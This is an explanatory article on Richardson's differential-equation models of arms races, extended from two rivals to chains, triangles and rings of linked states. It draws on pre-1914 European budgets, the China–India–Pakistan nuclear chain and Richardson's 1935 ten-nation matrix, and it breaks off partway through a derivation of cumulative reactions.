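# Formal models of arms races among three or more linked rivals

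## The two-rival arms race model and what links a third rival

In an arms race, hostile states build up military strength in response to one another. The standard theory deals with two rivals, but many actual races involve more. When one state arms against a second, a third within range of the same weapons may arm as well, and the third state's own rivals may follow. The mathematical models of such linked races grew out of a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist, meteorologist and Quaker. He began to write the causes of war as equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. The work became widely known only after his death, with the publication of *Arms and Insecurity* in 1960 (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

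### Richardson's two equations

Suppose that nation A holds x units of arms and nation B holds y units, and let t be time in years. Richardson's equations are

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left side of the first line is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B, where the defence coefficient k is the number of arms A adds per year for each unit B holds. If k = 0.5 and B holds 100 units, A adds 50 units a year in response. The term −αx slows this growth. Arms cost money and strain patience, so the more A has, the more slowly it adds to them. The fatigue coefficient α measures the strength of this effect. The grievance term g is the arming A would do even if B had no arms. It is positive for a discontented nation and negative for a contented one. B's equation has the same form, with defence coefficient l, fatigue coefficient β and grievance term h.

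Richardson thought the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think" (quoted by Smith), not what would be good strategy. If both nations scrap all their arms, x and y are zero, so A's arms start to grow at the rate g and B's at the rate h. A nation with a positive grievance therefore begins to rearm at once. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson concluded that mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent.

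Arms levels rest where both growth rates are zero. For A this means αx = ky + g, or

x = (k/α)y + g/α

The fraction k/α is A's reaction ratio, b: the extra arms A finally holds for each extra unit that B holds, once fatigue has brought A's reaction to a halt. B's reaction ratio is l/β. Solving the two resting conditions together gives

x₀ = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl) and y₀ = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl)

so long as αβ and kl differ.

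Arms levels need not return to a resting point after something has pushed them off it. To find out whether they do, let X and Y be the distances of x and y from x₀ and y₀. The grievance terms cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. The solutions are sums of exponentials e^(λt), where λ satisfies λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0, so that

λ = ½[−(α + β) ± √((α − β)² + 4kl)]

With k and l positive, both roots are real numbers, and the root with the minus sign is always negative. The other root is negative, and every disturbance dies away, exactly when

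αβ > kl

This is the stability condition. It does not include the grievances, which determine where the resting point lies but not whether the two nations settle there.

Dividing both sides by αβ turns the condition into (k/α)(l/β) < 1, so the product of the two reaction ratios must be less than one. Suppose A decides, independently of B, to hold one more unit. B eventually adds l/β units in reply, A answers that reply with (k/α)(l/β) units, and so on. These successive additions shrink and their total is finite if the product is less than one, but they grow if it is greater than one.

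### A stable pair and an unstable pair

Suppose, as an invented example, that both fatigue coefficients are 2, both defence coefficients are 1 and both grievance terms are 10. Then αβ = 4 and kl = 1, so the pair is stable, and each nation rests at 30/3 = 10 units. If A suddenly acquires 4 extra units, B starts to arm while A, now over-extended, cuts back. After one year A holds about 10.8 units and B about 10.6, and after three years both are near 10.1. If A's grievance term instead rises permanently from 10 to 12, the effect is lasting but limited. A settles 1.33 units higher and B 0.67 higher, whereas A would have settled 1 unit higher if B had not responded.

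Exchanging the coefficients, so that fatigue is 1 and defence is 2 on each side, makes αβ equal to 1 and kl equal to 4. The formula then gives a resting point of minus 10 units each. Two nations that start with no arms hold about 17 units each after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three.

With the same unstable coefficients, even two contented nations that bear each other no ill will (grievance terms of minus 10) can enter an arms race. The resting point is then 10 units each, but it is unstable. If both nations begin with 9 units, they disarm completely in a little over two years, whereas if both begin with 11, they hold about 30 each after three years and keep arming. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggressive intent (a high g) is defensiveness (a high k), and an observer who sees only the growing arsenals cannot easily tell the two apart.

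Richardson also tried a version in which a nation reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, with K(y − x) in place of ky. This adds K to the nation's fatigue coefficient. With L as the other side's coefficient, the stability condition becomes (α + K)(β + L) > KL, which always holds, so runaway races could never happen. He rejected this version as an adequate description because arms races do occur, but he allowed that rivalry of this kind has some effect.

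### The European figures for 1909 to 1913

Richardson first applied his model to the years before the First World War. He treated the alliance of France and Russia as one nation and that of Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and used their defence budgets. The figures below, in millions of pounds sterling, come from *Arms and Insecurity*, as reported in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

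| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

Because the two alliances were similar in size, he assumed that they shared one defence coefficient k and one fatigue coefficient α. Adding the two equations then gives a single equation for the total:

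d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) + g + h

He also let x stand for a side's defence budget minus its exports to the other side, so that trade counted as negative armament and x could fall below zero. If trade stays constant, the yearly rise in total spending, plotted against the total, should fall on a straight line with slope k − α. The four points lie remarkably close to such a line. Its slope is about 0.73 per year, so k is larger than α and the pair is unstable. The line meets zero growth at about £195 million, which Richardson interpreted as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million. The excess over £195 million slightly more than doubled every year, from £4.2 million in 1909 to 9.8, 19.9, 43.7 and 94.0 million in the following years.

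The fit is striking but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a line with two free constants is fitted to only four points. The slope gives the difference between k and α but not their separate values, so it can't give the reaction ratio. Adding the alliances together also hides when each country changed its spending. German spending fell in 1910 and was still below its 1909 level in 1911, while France and Russia both spent more each year. German spending then jumped by 40 per cent in 1913. Smith raises the deeper problem that quite different processes produce the same exponential curve. Each country's arms industries and general staff could push its budget up at a steady rate without reacting to anyone abroad, or both sides could be reacting to a third country. Britain is missing from the table, though its policy before the war, in Smith's account, was to keep a fleet as large as the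 next two navies combined.

### Spending or weapons

In the table, x is money spent in a year, but it could equally be a stock, such as the number of warships afloat or of nuclear warheads. Smith sees this flexibility as both the strength and the weakness of the model, because it fits many settings but commits its user to very little in any of them.

The choice changes what stability means. If a state spends 10 units on weapons every year, its spending is stable, but its arsenal may still be growing. If nothing wears out, the arsenal grows by 10 units a year without end. If a tenth of it wears out each year, it grows until it reaches 100 units, where losses match purchases. A neighbour who counts missiles would see an arms race for years, even though the budget never changes. Conversely, a state can halve its budget and remain as dangerous as before for a long time.

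The meaning of the fatigue coefficient, α, also varies. Richardson used it to represent weariness and expense. Smith points out that it could equally measure how fast a state adjusts towards its desired arms level, or bureaucratic inertia, and that estimating α from data cannot show which. When x is a stock, α also includes wear and obsolescence. Another drawback of budgets is that they measure what goes into an armed force rather than what it can do, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money.

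Units also matter because A's reaction ratio can be meaningfully compared with one only if both states measure their arms in the same unit. If A counts submarines and B counts anti-submarine frigates, the ratio is in submarines per frigate. The product of the two ratios has no units, so the stability condition does not depend on how each state measures its arms. But a claim that a buildup grows as it moves from one state to the next requires a common unit.

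### How a third state comes in

Adding a third state, C, requires a third equation, with a separate defence coefficient for each rival C reacts to, and a new term for C's arms in both A's and B's equations. Stability is then harder to determine, because three states can be stable in every pair but unstable together. The first step is to find which of the new coefficients are non-zero. A non-zero coefficient means that one state reacts to another's arms, and this reaction is called a link.

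Links to third states arise because weapons bought against one rival can often reach another. The defence coefficient can be split into two factors: the share of a rival's arsenal that threatens a state, and the arms that state adds per year for each threatening unit. Suppose B has 100 missiles, of which 40 can reach C, and C adds half a missile a year for each of those 40. C's defence coefficient towards B is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If B refits the other 60 missiles with longer-range engines to reach a distant enemy, and they can then reach C too, the coefficient rises to 0.5, even though B has built no new missiles and may not have considered C.

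Political scientists call it a security dilemma when what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe, and a security trilemma when what one state does for safety against a second makes a third less safe. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian ambassador and disarmament negotiator, traces the word "trilemma" to a 2013 chapter by Linton Brooks and Mira Rapp-Hooper on American deterrence in the Pacific (Sood (2022), in *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*). Koblentz makes the wider point in *Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age* that most nuclear states face several potential adversaries, so a change in one state's nuclear policy "can have a cascading effect on the other states."

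An arms race may be harder to calm in a trilemma than in a security dilemma. The two states that frighten each other in a dilemma can at least talk to each other, but in a trilemma the first state may sincerely regard the third as uninvolved, and an agreement between the first two may leave the third as exposed as before.

### The strategic chain

The most developed example comes from southern Asia. In 2016 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, brought together former officials and scholars from the United States, China, India and Pakistan for three workshops. The resulting report, *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017), describes the four countries as a sequence in which Pakistan responds to India, India to Pakistan and China, and China to India and the United States. The participants thought that American missile defences and long-range conventional strike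 weapons could lead China to react, which could lead India to react, which could in turn affect Pakistan's choices.

Missile defence is a good test because the United States says it does not aim its defences at China. The American paper for the project states that they serve regional deterrence and will not meaningfully affect the strategic balance with China or Russia. Zhao Tong, who wrote the Chinese paper, explains Beijing's calculation. China had about 200 nuclear weapons at the time, and only a fraction of them were on missiles that could reach the continental United States. An American first strike might leave very few of those, and even a small defence might then stop them. The dispute is over the first factor in the defence coefficient, the share of an arsenal that threatens a state. That share is whatever the threatened state believes it to be, and the owner's assurances may not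 change the belief. Sood gives a sharper example. The United States placed the THAAD anti-missile system in South Korea, ostensibly against North Korean missiles, but China saw it as part of a plan to neutralise China's own deterrent.

The Diplomat's 2020 article *Triangles of Instability* traces the effects of American missile defences, meant to counter North Korea or other small arsenals, through China and India to Pakistan. China was developing missiles with several separately aimed warheads, as well as hypersonic gliders, to get past these defences. The same weapons make it harder for India to trust that its own nuclear forces would survive an attack. India is responding with a force of missile submarines that would give it a secure means of retaliating against China. Pakistan, however, worries that India might use those submarines for a first strike on Pakistani weapons.

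Each step in this story is plausible, but the steps rest on analysts' readings of motive rather than measured coefficients, and the motives are mixed. Zhao also attributes China's modernisation to a richer economy and to its leaders' conviction that the country must master every major defence technology, sometimes with no plan to deploy it. In Richardson's terms, a richer China has a lower fatigue coefficient, and the wish for mastery belongs in the grievance term. Neither is related to American missile defence. Bolt, in *Strategic stability in a new era*, counts uncertainty about the reasoning behind China's buildup among the new challenges to stability. Attributing the whole buildup to the American link would overstate that link, perhaps by a lot.

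### Links that run mostly one way

India watches China closely in this chain, but China pays little attention to India. Sood calls India's nuclear capability a minor consideration for China and observes that the nuclear issue did not surface even after the deadly border clash of 2020. Dalton (2013), in *Strategic Triangle*, similarly judged that India is secondary to the United States and Russia in China's nuclear planning. The Chinese scholar Lou Chunhao (2023), in *Geopolitical ‘Entanglements’ and the China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, also writes that Chinese strategists seldom discuss the nuclear issue with India. Lou adds that China has no wish to be part of a nuclear chain, yet the dynamic among the three countries operates anyway.

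An Indian, an American and a Chinese author agree on this point, which makes it one of the firmer facts about the region, though it may not stay true. Zhao wrote in 2017 that India's longer-range missiles, multiple warheads and submarines had begun to concern China, which would make the coefficient small but growing.

In the two equations, a one-way link can transmit a buildup but cannot, by itself, cause a runaway race. If A is China, B is India and k is zero, the stability condition αβ > kl becomes αβ > 0, which always holds. China settles at g/α whatever India does, and India settles at a level that depends on China's. An increase in China's arms raises India's by that increase multiplied by India's reaction ratio, but India's increase does not raise China's arms in turn.

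Something similar may hold between India and Pakistan, at least for warhead numbers. Pakistan aims its nuclear force only at India, and according to Sood, the size of India's arsenal will determine the size of Pakistan's. But Rajesh Rajagopalan, who wrote the Indian paper for the Brookings project, reported that India had not responded to Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons or to the pace of its warhead production. He attributes this to India's doctrine that nuclear weapons are purely a means of retaliation, for which matching numbers has little point.

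Rajagopalan also holds that Pakistan's nuclear progress in the 1980s forced India to develop nuclear weapons. Sood puts more weight on China, and cites the letter that Prime Minister Vajpayee sent to President Clinton after India's tests of 1998. In it, Vajpayee complained of a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962 and had helped another neighbour become a covert nuclear power. Pakistan tested within a fortnight. Defence coefficients evidently change over time, and a link that was strong when India decided whether to have nuclear weapons may be weak when it decides how many to build.

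### Pairs, a triangle or a chain

The pattern of links matters as much as their strength. In a chain, the states form a line and each is linked only to its neighbours. In a triangle, all three states are linked to one another. A ring is a chain whose ends are joined, so a buildup can travel all the way round and return to where it started. A ring of three states is a triangle, but in a ring of four or more, each state still has only two neighbours, so not all the states are linked to one another.

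Specialists disagree over which pattern describes southern Asia. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* analyses two separate nuclear pairs, India with China and India with Pakistan. Dalton argues that focusing on pairs hides important causes of the competition. He prefers a triangle with China at the top, competing with India and cooperating with Pakistan. South Asian Voices also calls a view by pairs incomplete, and places the triangle within a longer chain that includes the United States. Yuan also holds that no one can properly examine the triangle without considering the American role. The 2020 article in The Diplomat adds Russia and describes two triangles, India–Pakistan–China and China–United States–Russia, that meet at China. Sood uses nearly all of these terms. His title refers to a trilemma, and he places China where two triangles cross and describes the pairs as coupled into chains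 in which some links may be tighter than others.

This dispute is partly about vocabulary, but the equations make the rest answerable. Two pairs that share a member already form a chain if the shared member has a single arsenal that both of its rivals fear. They stay separate only if India keeps one force that threatens only China and another that threatens only Pakistan. India's own position suggests that it does not. Einhorn and Sidhu report that India resists nuclear limits with Pakistan because they would restrict its options towards China, an objection that makes sense only if the same weapons serve for both. The Pakistani paper in their volume contains a complaint about this overlap, that India could use its most advanced missiles more effectively against Pakistan than against China.

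The chain closes into a triangle only if China and Pakistan are linked, but neither fears the other. China's help to Pakistan's weapons programme in earlier decades is well documented, although Dalton found no public evidence of similar help since the late 1990s, despite Indian allegations. Such help makes arming cheaper for Pakistan, which lowers its fatigue coefficient. But it is not a reaction to Chinese arms, so it is not a link in the model's equations. A link would exist if Pakistan armed less because China, as a friend, had armed more, which would make Pakistan's reaction coefficient negative.

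On present evidence, the best first description of the nuclear competition seems to be a chain with some nearly one-way links, though the China–Pakistan side remains an open question. The American end of the chain is still as relevant as before. *Stability at the Nuclear Edge* (Wieninger and Malji, 2026) treats the growing entanglement of China, India and Pakistan as complicating US efforts to deter attacks on the United States and its allies.

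## When three or more rivals are stable in pairs but unstable together

Richardson found that three nations can satisfy the stability condition αβ > kl in every pair and still arm without limit once all three react at the same time. An analyst who has tested each pair therefore still needs to know how the rivals are linked, for example whether China, India and Pakistan form a chain or a triangle.

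### Equations for any number of nations

Number the nations from 1 to n, and let xᵢ be the arms that nation i holds. Each nation has its own fatigue coefficient αᵢ and grievance term gᵢ, and a separate defence coefficient kᵢⱼ for each rival j. Its arms change at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ − αᵢxᵢ + Σ kᵢⱼxⱼ

where the sum covers every nation j other than i. The reacting nation comes first in the subscript, so k₁₂ is nation 1's reaction to nation 2, and k₂₁ is nation 2's reaction to nation 1. Ten nations have ten fatigue coefficients and ninety defence coefficients, many of which may be zero.

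The coefficients fit into a square array, or matrix, usually called A. For three nations it looks like this:

| | to nation 1 | to nation 2 | to nation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation 1 reacts | −α₁ | k₁₂ | k₁₃ |
| Nation 2 reacts | k₂₁ | −α₂ | k₂₃ |
| Nation 3 reacts | k₃₁ | k₃₂ | −α₃ |

With x for the list of arms levels and g for the list of grievances, all n equations become one line:

dx/dt = Ax + g

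A nation's entry in Ax is the sum of the coefficients in its row, each multiplied by the arms of the nation whose column it is in. Arms levels stay constant when Ax + g = 0. A deviation X from that point satisfies dX/dt = AX, because the grievances g cancel as they did with two nations.

Most disturbances change their proportions over time. If one nation suddenly acquires extra arms, its rivals soon have extra arms too. But some patterns keep their proportions and only grow or shrink. If V is such a pattern, then AV = λV for some number λ, and after t years the disturbance is e^(λt) times its original size. V is called an eigenvector and λ an eigenvalue, which here is a growth rate per year. A system of n nations normally has n of these patterns, and every disturbance is a mixture of them. One positive growth rate is enough to make the system unstable, because that part of the mixture eventually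 outgrows the rest. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers. Arms then swing up and down as they grow or shrink, and the real part of λ gives the rate. The system is stable exactly when all the real parts are negative.

Two identical rivals have two patterns. In the first, an arms race, both hold a surplus, which grows at the rate k − α. In the second, one holds a surplus and the other an equal deficit, and this imbalance changes at the rate −k − α, so it always dies away.

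### Three stable pairs, one unstable triplet

Three rivals may be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable, according to a result from Richardson's *Arms and Insecurity* that Niall MacKay quotes in *When Lanchester met Richardson* (2018). Richardson also found that the three are always unstable together if every pair is unstable.

In an invented example, each nation has a fatigue coefficient of 1, a defence coefficient of 0.6 towards each rival and a grievance term of 10. Any two of them form a stable pair because αβ = 1 is greater than kl = 0.36. The pair's growth rates are −0.4 and −1.6, and each nation settles at 25 units.

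When all three rivals react to one another and each holds one unit more than before, each loses 1 unit a year through fatigue and gains 0.6 for each of its two rivals. The balance is −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = +0.2, so the shared surplus grows by about 22 per cent a year and doubles in three and a half years. Starting from no arms, each member of the pair holds 8 units after one year, 22 after five and 25 after ten, while each member of the triplet holds 11, 86 and 319. Each nation's temperament is the same in both cases, and the two are hard to tell apart in the first year.

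The triplet is unstable because each purchase draws replies from two rivals, and although each reply is smaller than the purchase, together they exceed it. In the pair, one extra unit brings a reply of 0.6, then a counter-reply of 0.36, and the additions shrink toward zero. In the triplet, both rivals reply with 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The next round adds 1.44 and the one after that 1.73.

The same reasoning covers any number of identical mutual rivals. If all n hold an equal surplus, each nation has n − 1 rivals to react to, and the surplus grows at (n − 1)k − α. In every other pattern the surpluses and deficits sum to zero. A nation's rivals together then hold exactly the opposite of its own surplus, so the pattern changes at −k − α and dies away. The system is stable when

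(n − 1)k < α

or, in terms of the reaction ratio, when b is below 1/(n − 1). With b = 0.2, a group of five mutual rivals is stable and a sixth member brings it exactly to the threshold. At the threshold the shared surplus neither grows nor fades, and positive grievances push arms up by the same amount every year without end.

For three identical nations, then, fatigue must be more than twice the defence coefficient. *A critique of the Richardson equations*, by Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, gives a weaker condition that is wrong. In their notation, k is the speed at which a party returns to its normal level, which corresponds to fatigue, and r is its reaction to each opponent. They report a stable resting point whenever k > r, as with two parties, but their three equations require k > 2r. Stability requires the last term of the characteristic equation to be positive, and with identical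 parties that term is k³ − 3kr² − 2r³, which factorises as (k − 2r)(k + r)². They print this term without one of the two products in which a reaction passes through all three parties. The example they plot as stable has r = 1/20 and k = 1/10, which is exactly at the threshold, so with a positive normal level arms would climb steadily and never settle.

When the three nations differ, the condition is only slightly longer. Let bᵢⱼ be nation i's reaction ratio towards nation j. So long as no link is negative, the triplet is stable exactly when

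b₁₂b₂₁ + b₁₃b₃₁ + b₂₃b₃₂ + b₁₂b₂₃b₃₁ + b₁₃b₃₂b₂₁ < 1

The first three terms are the products for each pair. The other two are products taken around all three nations, one in each direction. In the example, the pair products add up to 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 and the three-nation products to 2 × 0.216 = 0.43, for a total of 1.51. Checking the pairs compares each pair's product with 1 separately, but stability depends on the sum of all five terms.

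Checking rivals in pairs can also fail to detect instability. Suppose that nation 1 reacts only to nation 2, nation 2 only to nation 3, and nation 3 only to nation 1, each with a reaction ratio of 1.2. Every pair appears stable because no two nations react to each other, which makes every pair product zero. But a buildup that travels once around the ring returns 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73 times as large, so it keeps growing with each circuit.

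### A test for larger systems

With ten nations, there are too many possible round trips to sum over. In *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, the electrical engineer Dragoslav Šiljak (1976) borrowed a better method from economics. If no nation reduces its arms in response to a rival's, every off-diagonal entry of A is zero or positive, which makes A a Metzler matrix. Economists had studied these matrices because they describe markets in which a higher price for one good raises demand for the others. They had worked out the conditions under which prices in such markets settle, and Šiljak applied their results to arms.

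Reassuringly, arms levels in the model never become negative if they start at zero or above and grievances are not negative. The largest growth rate of a Metzler matrix is also always a real number, and the corresponding pattern of arms levels has no negative entries. So when linked rivals cross the threshold, the pattern that grows has nations arming together, rather than some gaining arms as others lose them.

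The stability test asks whether A has what economists call a quasidominant diagonal. Assign each nation i a positive weight dᵢ. The matrix passes if some choice of weights satisfies

dⱼαⱼ > Σ dᵢkᵢⱼ for every nation j

where the sum covers every nation i other than j. It runs down a column of the matrix, so it adds up the arming that one unit in nation j's hands provokes in everyone else. In words, each nation's fatigue, at its own weight, must outweigh all the reactions that it causes, at the weights of the nations that react.

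The test works by checking whether the weighted total of arms above the resting point must fall. Each surplus unit held by nation j lowers this total by dⱼαⱼ a year through that nation's own fatigue, and raises it by dᵢkᵢⱼ a year through each nation i that reacts. If the reduction exceeds the combined increases for every nation j, the total must fall, whatever the mix of surpluses. For matrices of this kind, a system passes the test if and only if it is stable.

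The result of the test can depend on the weights. In a chain of three nations with fatigue 1 and links of 0.6, the middle nation faces both of the others. The chain seems to fail with equal weights, because the middle nation provokes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 units of arming against its own fatigue of 1. If the middle nation has a weight of 1.4 and the end nations keep a weight of 1, the middle nation passes with 1.4 against 1.2 and each end nation passes with 1 against 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, so the chain is stable. A triangle with the same links fails with any weights, because adding its three inequalities would require the sum of the weights to exceed 1.2 times itself.

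If a whole system passes the test, any pair within it passes with the same weights, because leaving out the other nations only removes terms from the right-hand side. For a pair, the two inequalities are d₁α₁ > d₂k₂₁ and d₂α₂ > d₁k₁₂, and multiplying them gives Richardson's original condition, α₁α₂ > k₁₂k₂₁. A single unstable pair therefore makes the whole system unstable, regardless of the other nations. This result is stronger than the statement MacKay quotes, which covers only the case where all three pairs are unstable.

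Šiljak points out that every country in the race must also feel expense and fatigue if the race is to be stable. This is because the right-hand side of the test is never negative, so the left-hand side has to be positive for every nation. A nation with no fatigue and a grievance term of 10 adds at least 10 units a year forever, even if it has no rivals, and the arms of every nation that reacts to it keep growing too. High fatigue in other nations can't prevent this.

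Both consequences depend on the links being zero or positive. If a third state arms in response to the other two, but they arm less in response to it, the matrix contains negative links, and the third state can stabilise a pair that would be unstable on its own. Šiljak also used the test to study alliances, which he described as defence coefficients between partners falling towards zero.

*Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, an undergraduate thesis by Dresselhaus (2022), concludes instead that a stable system of three can contain an unstable pair, but its stability test is wrong for three nations. The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, which here are the growth rates, and the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is also the sum of the eigenvalues. Two nations are stable when the determinant is positive and the trace is negative. The thesis applies the same test to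 three nations, but a stable system of three has a negative determinant, because the product of three negative numbers is negative. The triplet with growth rates of 0.2, −1.6 and −1.6 has a determinant of about +0.51 and a trace of −3, so it passes the test although it is unstable. Because the thesis assumes that each two states react equally to each other, every system of three that passes its test has one positive growth rate. Its results for three countries are therefore unreliable.

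### How the threshold depends on the pattern of links

The table below is an illustration with identical nations and identical two-way links. It gives the value that the reaction ratio b must stay below for stability, and the largest growth rate when b is 0.6 and fatigue is 1.

| Pattern | b must stay below | Growth rate per year at b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Chain of three | 0.71 | −0.15 |
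| Chain of four | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| Chain of five | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| Very long chain | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Triangle, or a ring of any size | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Four mutual rivals | 0.33 | +0.80 |

For a chain of n nations the threshold is 1/(2 cos(π/(n + 1))), which falls towards one half as the chain lengthens. If every nation has the same number of rivals, m, the threshold is 1/m whatever the size of the system. A ring of four and a ring of forty therefore have the same threshold, one half, because each nation has two rivals in both. A long chain approaches this value because all its members except the two at the ends also have two rivals, and the effect of the end nations shrinks as the chain grows. Four mutual rivals have a much lower threshold, one third, because each has a third rival.

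Concentrating the links on one nation lowers the threshold less. If one nation faces m rivals that ignore one another, the threshold is 1/√m, so it falls to one half with four rivals.

Near the threshold, even a stable system can settle slowly and at high levels of arms. In the chain of four with b = 0.6, the slowest part of a disturbance takes about 24 years to halve, compared with less than two years in a pair. With a grievance term of 10 for each nation, each nation in the pair rests at 25 units. In the chain of three, the ends rest at 57 units and the middle nation at 79, and in the chain of four, the ends rest at 250 and the inner two at 400. Someone watching the chain of four for a decade would see four nations arming heavily and could reasonably conclude that the race had no limit.

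Southern Asia shows why the calculation must include the direction of links. If two-way links of 0.6 joined China to India and India to Pakistan, the three countries would be stable, but adding a two-way link of 0.6 between China and Pakistan would start a runaway arms race. If instead India responds to China but China does not respond to India, and China and Pakistan have no link, the sum for the three countries reduces to India's reaction ratio towards Pakistan multiplied by Pakistan's towards India. China's arms would then affect stability only if China began to respond to India or Pakistan.

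### Richardson's matrix for 1935

Richardson tried to fill in a matrix for ten real nations. He had no statistical method for estimating the coefficients, so in September 1938, after years of following the British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*, he wrote down his own judgement of how the nations had stood towards one another in 1935. He apologised for the exercise as "partaking not only of science but also of art or perhaps, alas, of caricature."

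The political scientist Michael Ward reprints the matrix in *Back to the Future*, with every entry multiplied by 30 as in Richardson's book. The matrix is easy to read backwards, and Ward's commentary on it is confusing. Each entry is the row country's reaction to the column country's arms, so the 36 in Germany's row under Czechoslovakia is Germany's reaction to Czechoslovak arms, and the 2 in Czechoslovakia's row under Germany is its reaction to German arms. Czechoslovakia's coefficient is the smaller one even though Germany was about to dismember the country. Size may be part of the reason, because a small state that is badly frightened can still add only a little for each unit that a large neighbour holds. The product of the two reaction coefficients does not depend on size in this way. It is 72, against 900 for the product of the two fatigue coefficients, so this pair is very stable.

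Size cannot explain everything, though, since France's largest coefficient is only 4. Adding up the reactions in each row shows what Richardson believed about each nation:

| Nation | Sum of reactions to others | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 3 | 30 |
| China | 30 | 30 |
| France | 8 | 54 |
| Germany | 165 | 30 |
| Great Britain and Northern Ireland | 12 | 45 |
| Italy | 72 | 15 |
| Japan | 84 | 30 |
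| Poland | 21 | 30 |
| United States | 20 | 21 |
| Soviet Union | 23 | 30 |

If all ten nations held equal arms, and grievances were set aside, only Germany, Italy and Japan, which later fought as the Axis, would be adding to theirs. Richardson may have judged them well, but he was writing three years after the date of the matrix, in the month of the Munich crisis, and he relied on British news. France has the strongest fatigue in the table, at 54, although Ward says Britain does.

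The matrix as a whole is unstable. Ward reports a determinant of −0.37 before the multiplication by 30. In a stable system of ten nations, all ten growth rates are negative, so their product, the determinant, is positive. The negative determinant therefore means that at least one growth rate is positive. Yet the pair with the largest single coefficient, Germany's 72, is stable. That coefficient is evidently Germany's reaction to the Soviet Union, and no Soviet coefficient is larger than 8, so the product is at most 576, again below 900. An analysis of only this pair, the most alarming rivalry of 1935, would have missed the instability.

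Richardson could not easily calculate by hand how ten linked nations would arm over time. About eighty years later, Ward did the calculation on a computer in a weekend, and he knew of nobody who had done it before. He took the starting levels from military budgets in *The Literary Digest* of 23 February 1935, which Richardson had also used. His curves for France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all rise explosively. Ward notes that these countries' spending did grow exponentially and that they were caught up in the Second World War by September 1939.

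This supports the model less than it may seem to, because any matrix with a positive growth rate eventually produces explosive curves. Richardson's choice of coefficients already determined the result. Ward does not measure how closely the curves follow actual spending, and he thinks they probably rise too fast. In his view, Richardson underestimated how much high spending discourages further increases, at least in peacetime, and let each nation react to too many others. The simulation does show that Richardson's reading of the news in 1938, taken literally, implied a runaway race.

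Ward would like to build such a matrix for the present, replacing Richardson's judgement with counts of hostile acts between thirteen countries in 2017, drawn from news reports. The counts don't measure fatigue. Ward observes that military spending in most of the thirteen was changing by no more than a percent or two a year, and infers that each country's fatigue must roughly offset the sum of its reactions to the others. If the two were exactly equal in every row, the largest growth rate would be zero and the system would be at the threshold. Richardson similarly expected that the world would mostly "be content with just enough stability" (quoted in MacKay). But spending also changes slowly when a system has come to rest far below the threshold, so a few years of slow change don't show how close the thirteen countries are to it.

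## When a buildup grows or shrinks as it passes from rival to rival

Amplification means that one state's buildup produces a larger buildup in the next state along the links, and damping means that it produces a smaller one. Damping is easy to confuse with stability because the two coincide for a pair of identical rivals, but a larger group can be stable and still turn a small buildup into a large one.

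### Chains and rings with one-way links

Suppose four states form a chain in which each reacts only to the one before it. State 2 has a reaction ratio of 0.8 towards state 1, state 3 has a ratio of 0.5 towards state 2, and state 4 has a ratio of 1.2 towards state 3. If state 1 permanently adds one unit of arms, state 2 eventually adds 0.8, state 3 adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and state 4 adds 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. State 4 adds more than state 3 but less than half as much as state 1. In any one-way chain, the last state's eventual response to each unit the first state adds is the product of the reaction ratios along the chain.

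If every ratio is 1.5 instead, the four increases are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, and the tenth state of a longer chain would add 38. The chain is still stable, because nothing feeds back to state 1. Its growth rates are the negatives of the fatigue coefficients, however large the reaction ratios are.

Amplification of this kind takes time to show. With a fatigue coefficient of 1 per year, state 1 gets halfway to its new level in about eight months, and each further link adds roughly a year to that time. After two years the four states have added 0.86, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.48 units, which looks like damping, but the order later reverses.

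If state 1 also reacts to state 4, the line becomes a ring. The ratios of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2 multiply to 0.48, and a ratio of 1.5 on the closing link brings the product to 0.72. Each trip around the ring then returns 72 per cent of the increase that started it, and state 1 ends 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6 units higher instead of 1. A one-way ring is stable only if the product of its ratios is below one, so some links can amplify a buildup as long as others damp it by more. In this ring, the closing ratio must stay below 1/0.48 ≈ 2.1.

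### Adding up the rounds of reaction

With two-way links a buildup also travels backwards, and a single product no longer gives the answer. Let B be the matrix of reaction ratios, with the reacting state's ratios in its row and zeros on the diagonal. At rest, each state holds what it would hold on its own plus its reactions to the others, so

x = c + Bx

where c lists each state's grievance term divided by its fatigue coefficient. Now let p be a lasting push, meaning an increase in what one or more states would hold on their own. The rivals answer with Bp, the answers to those answers come to B²p, and the total change is

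Δx = p + Bp + B²p + B³p + … = (I − B)⁻¹p

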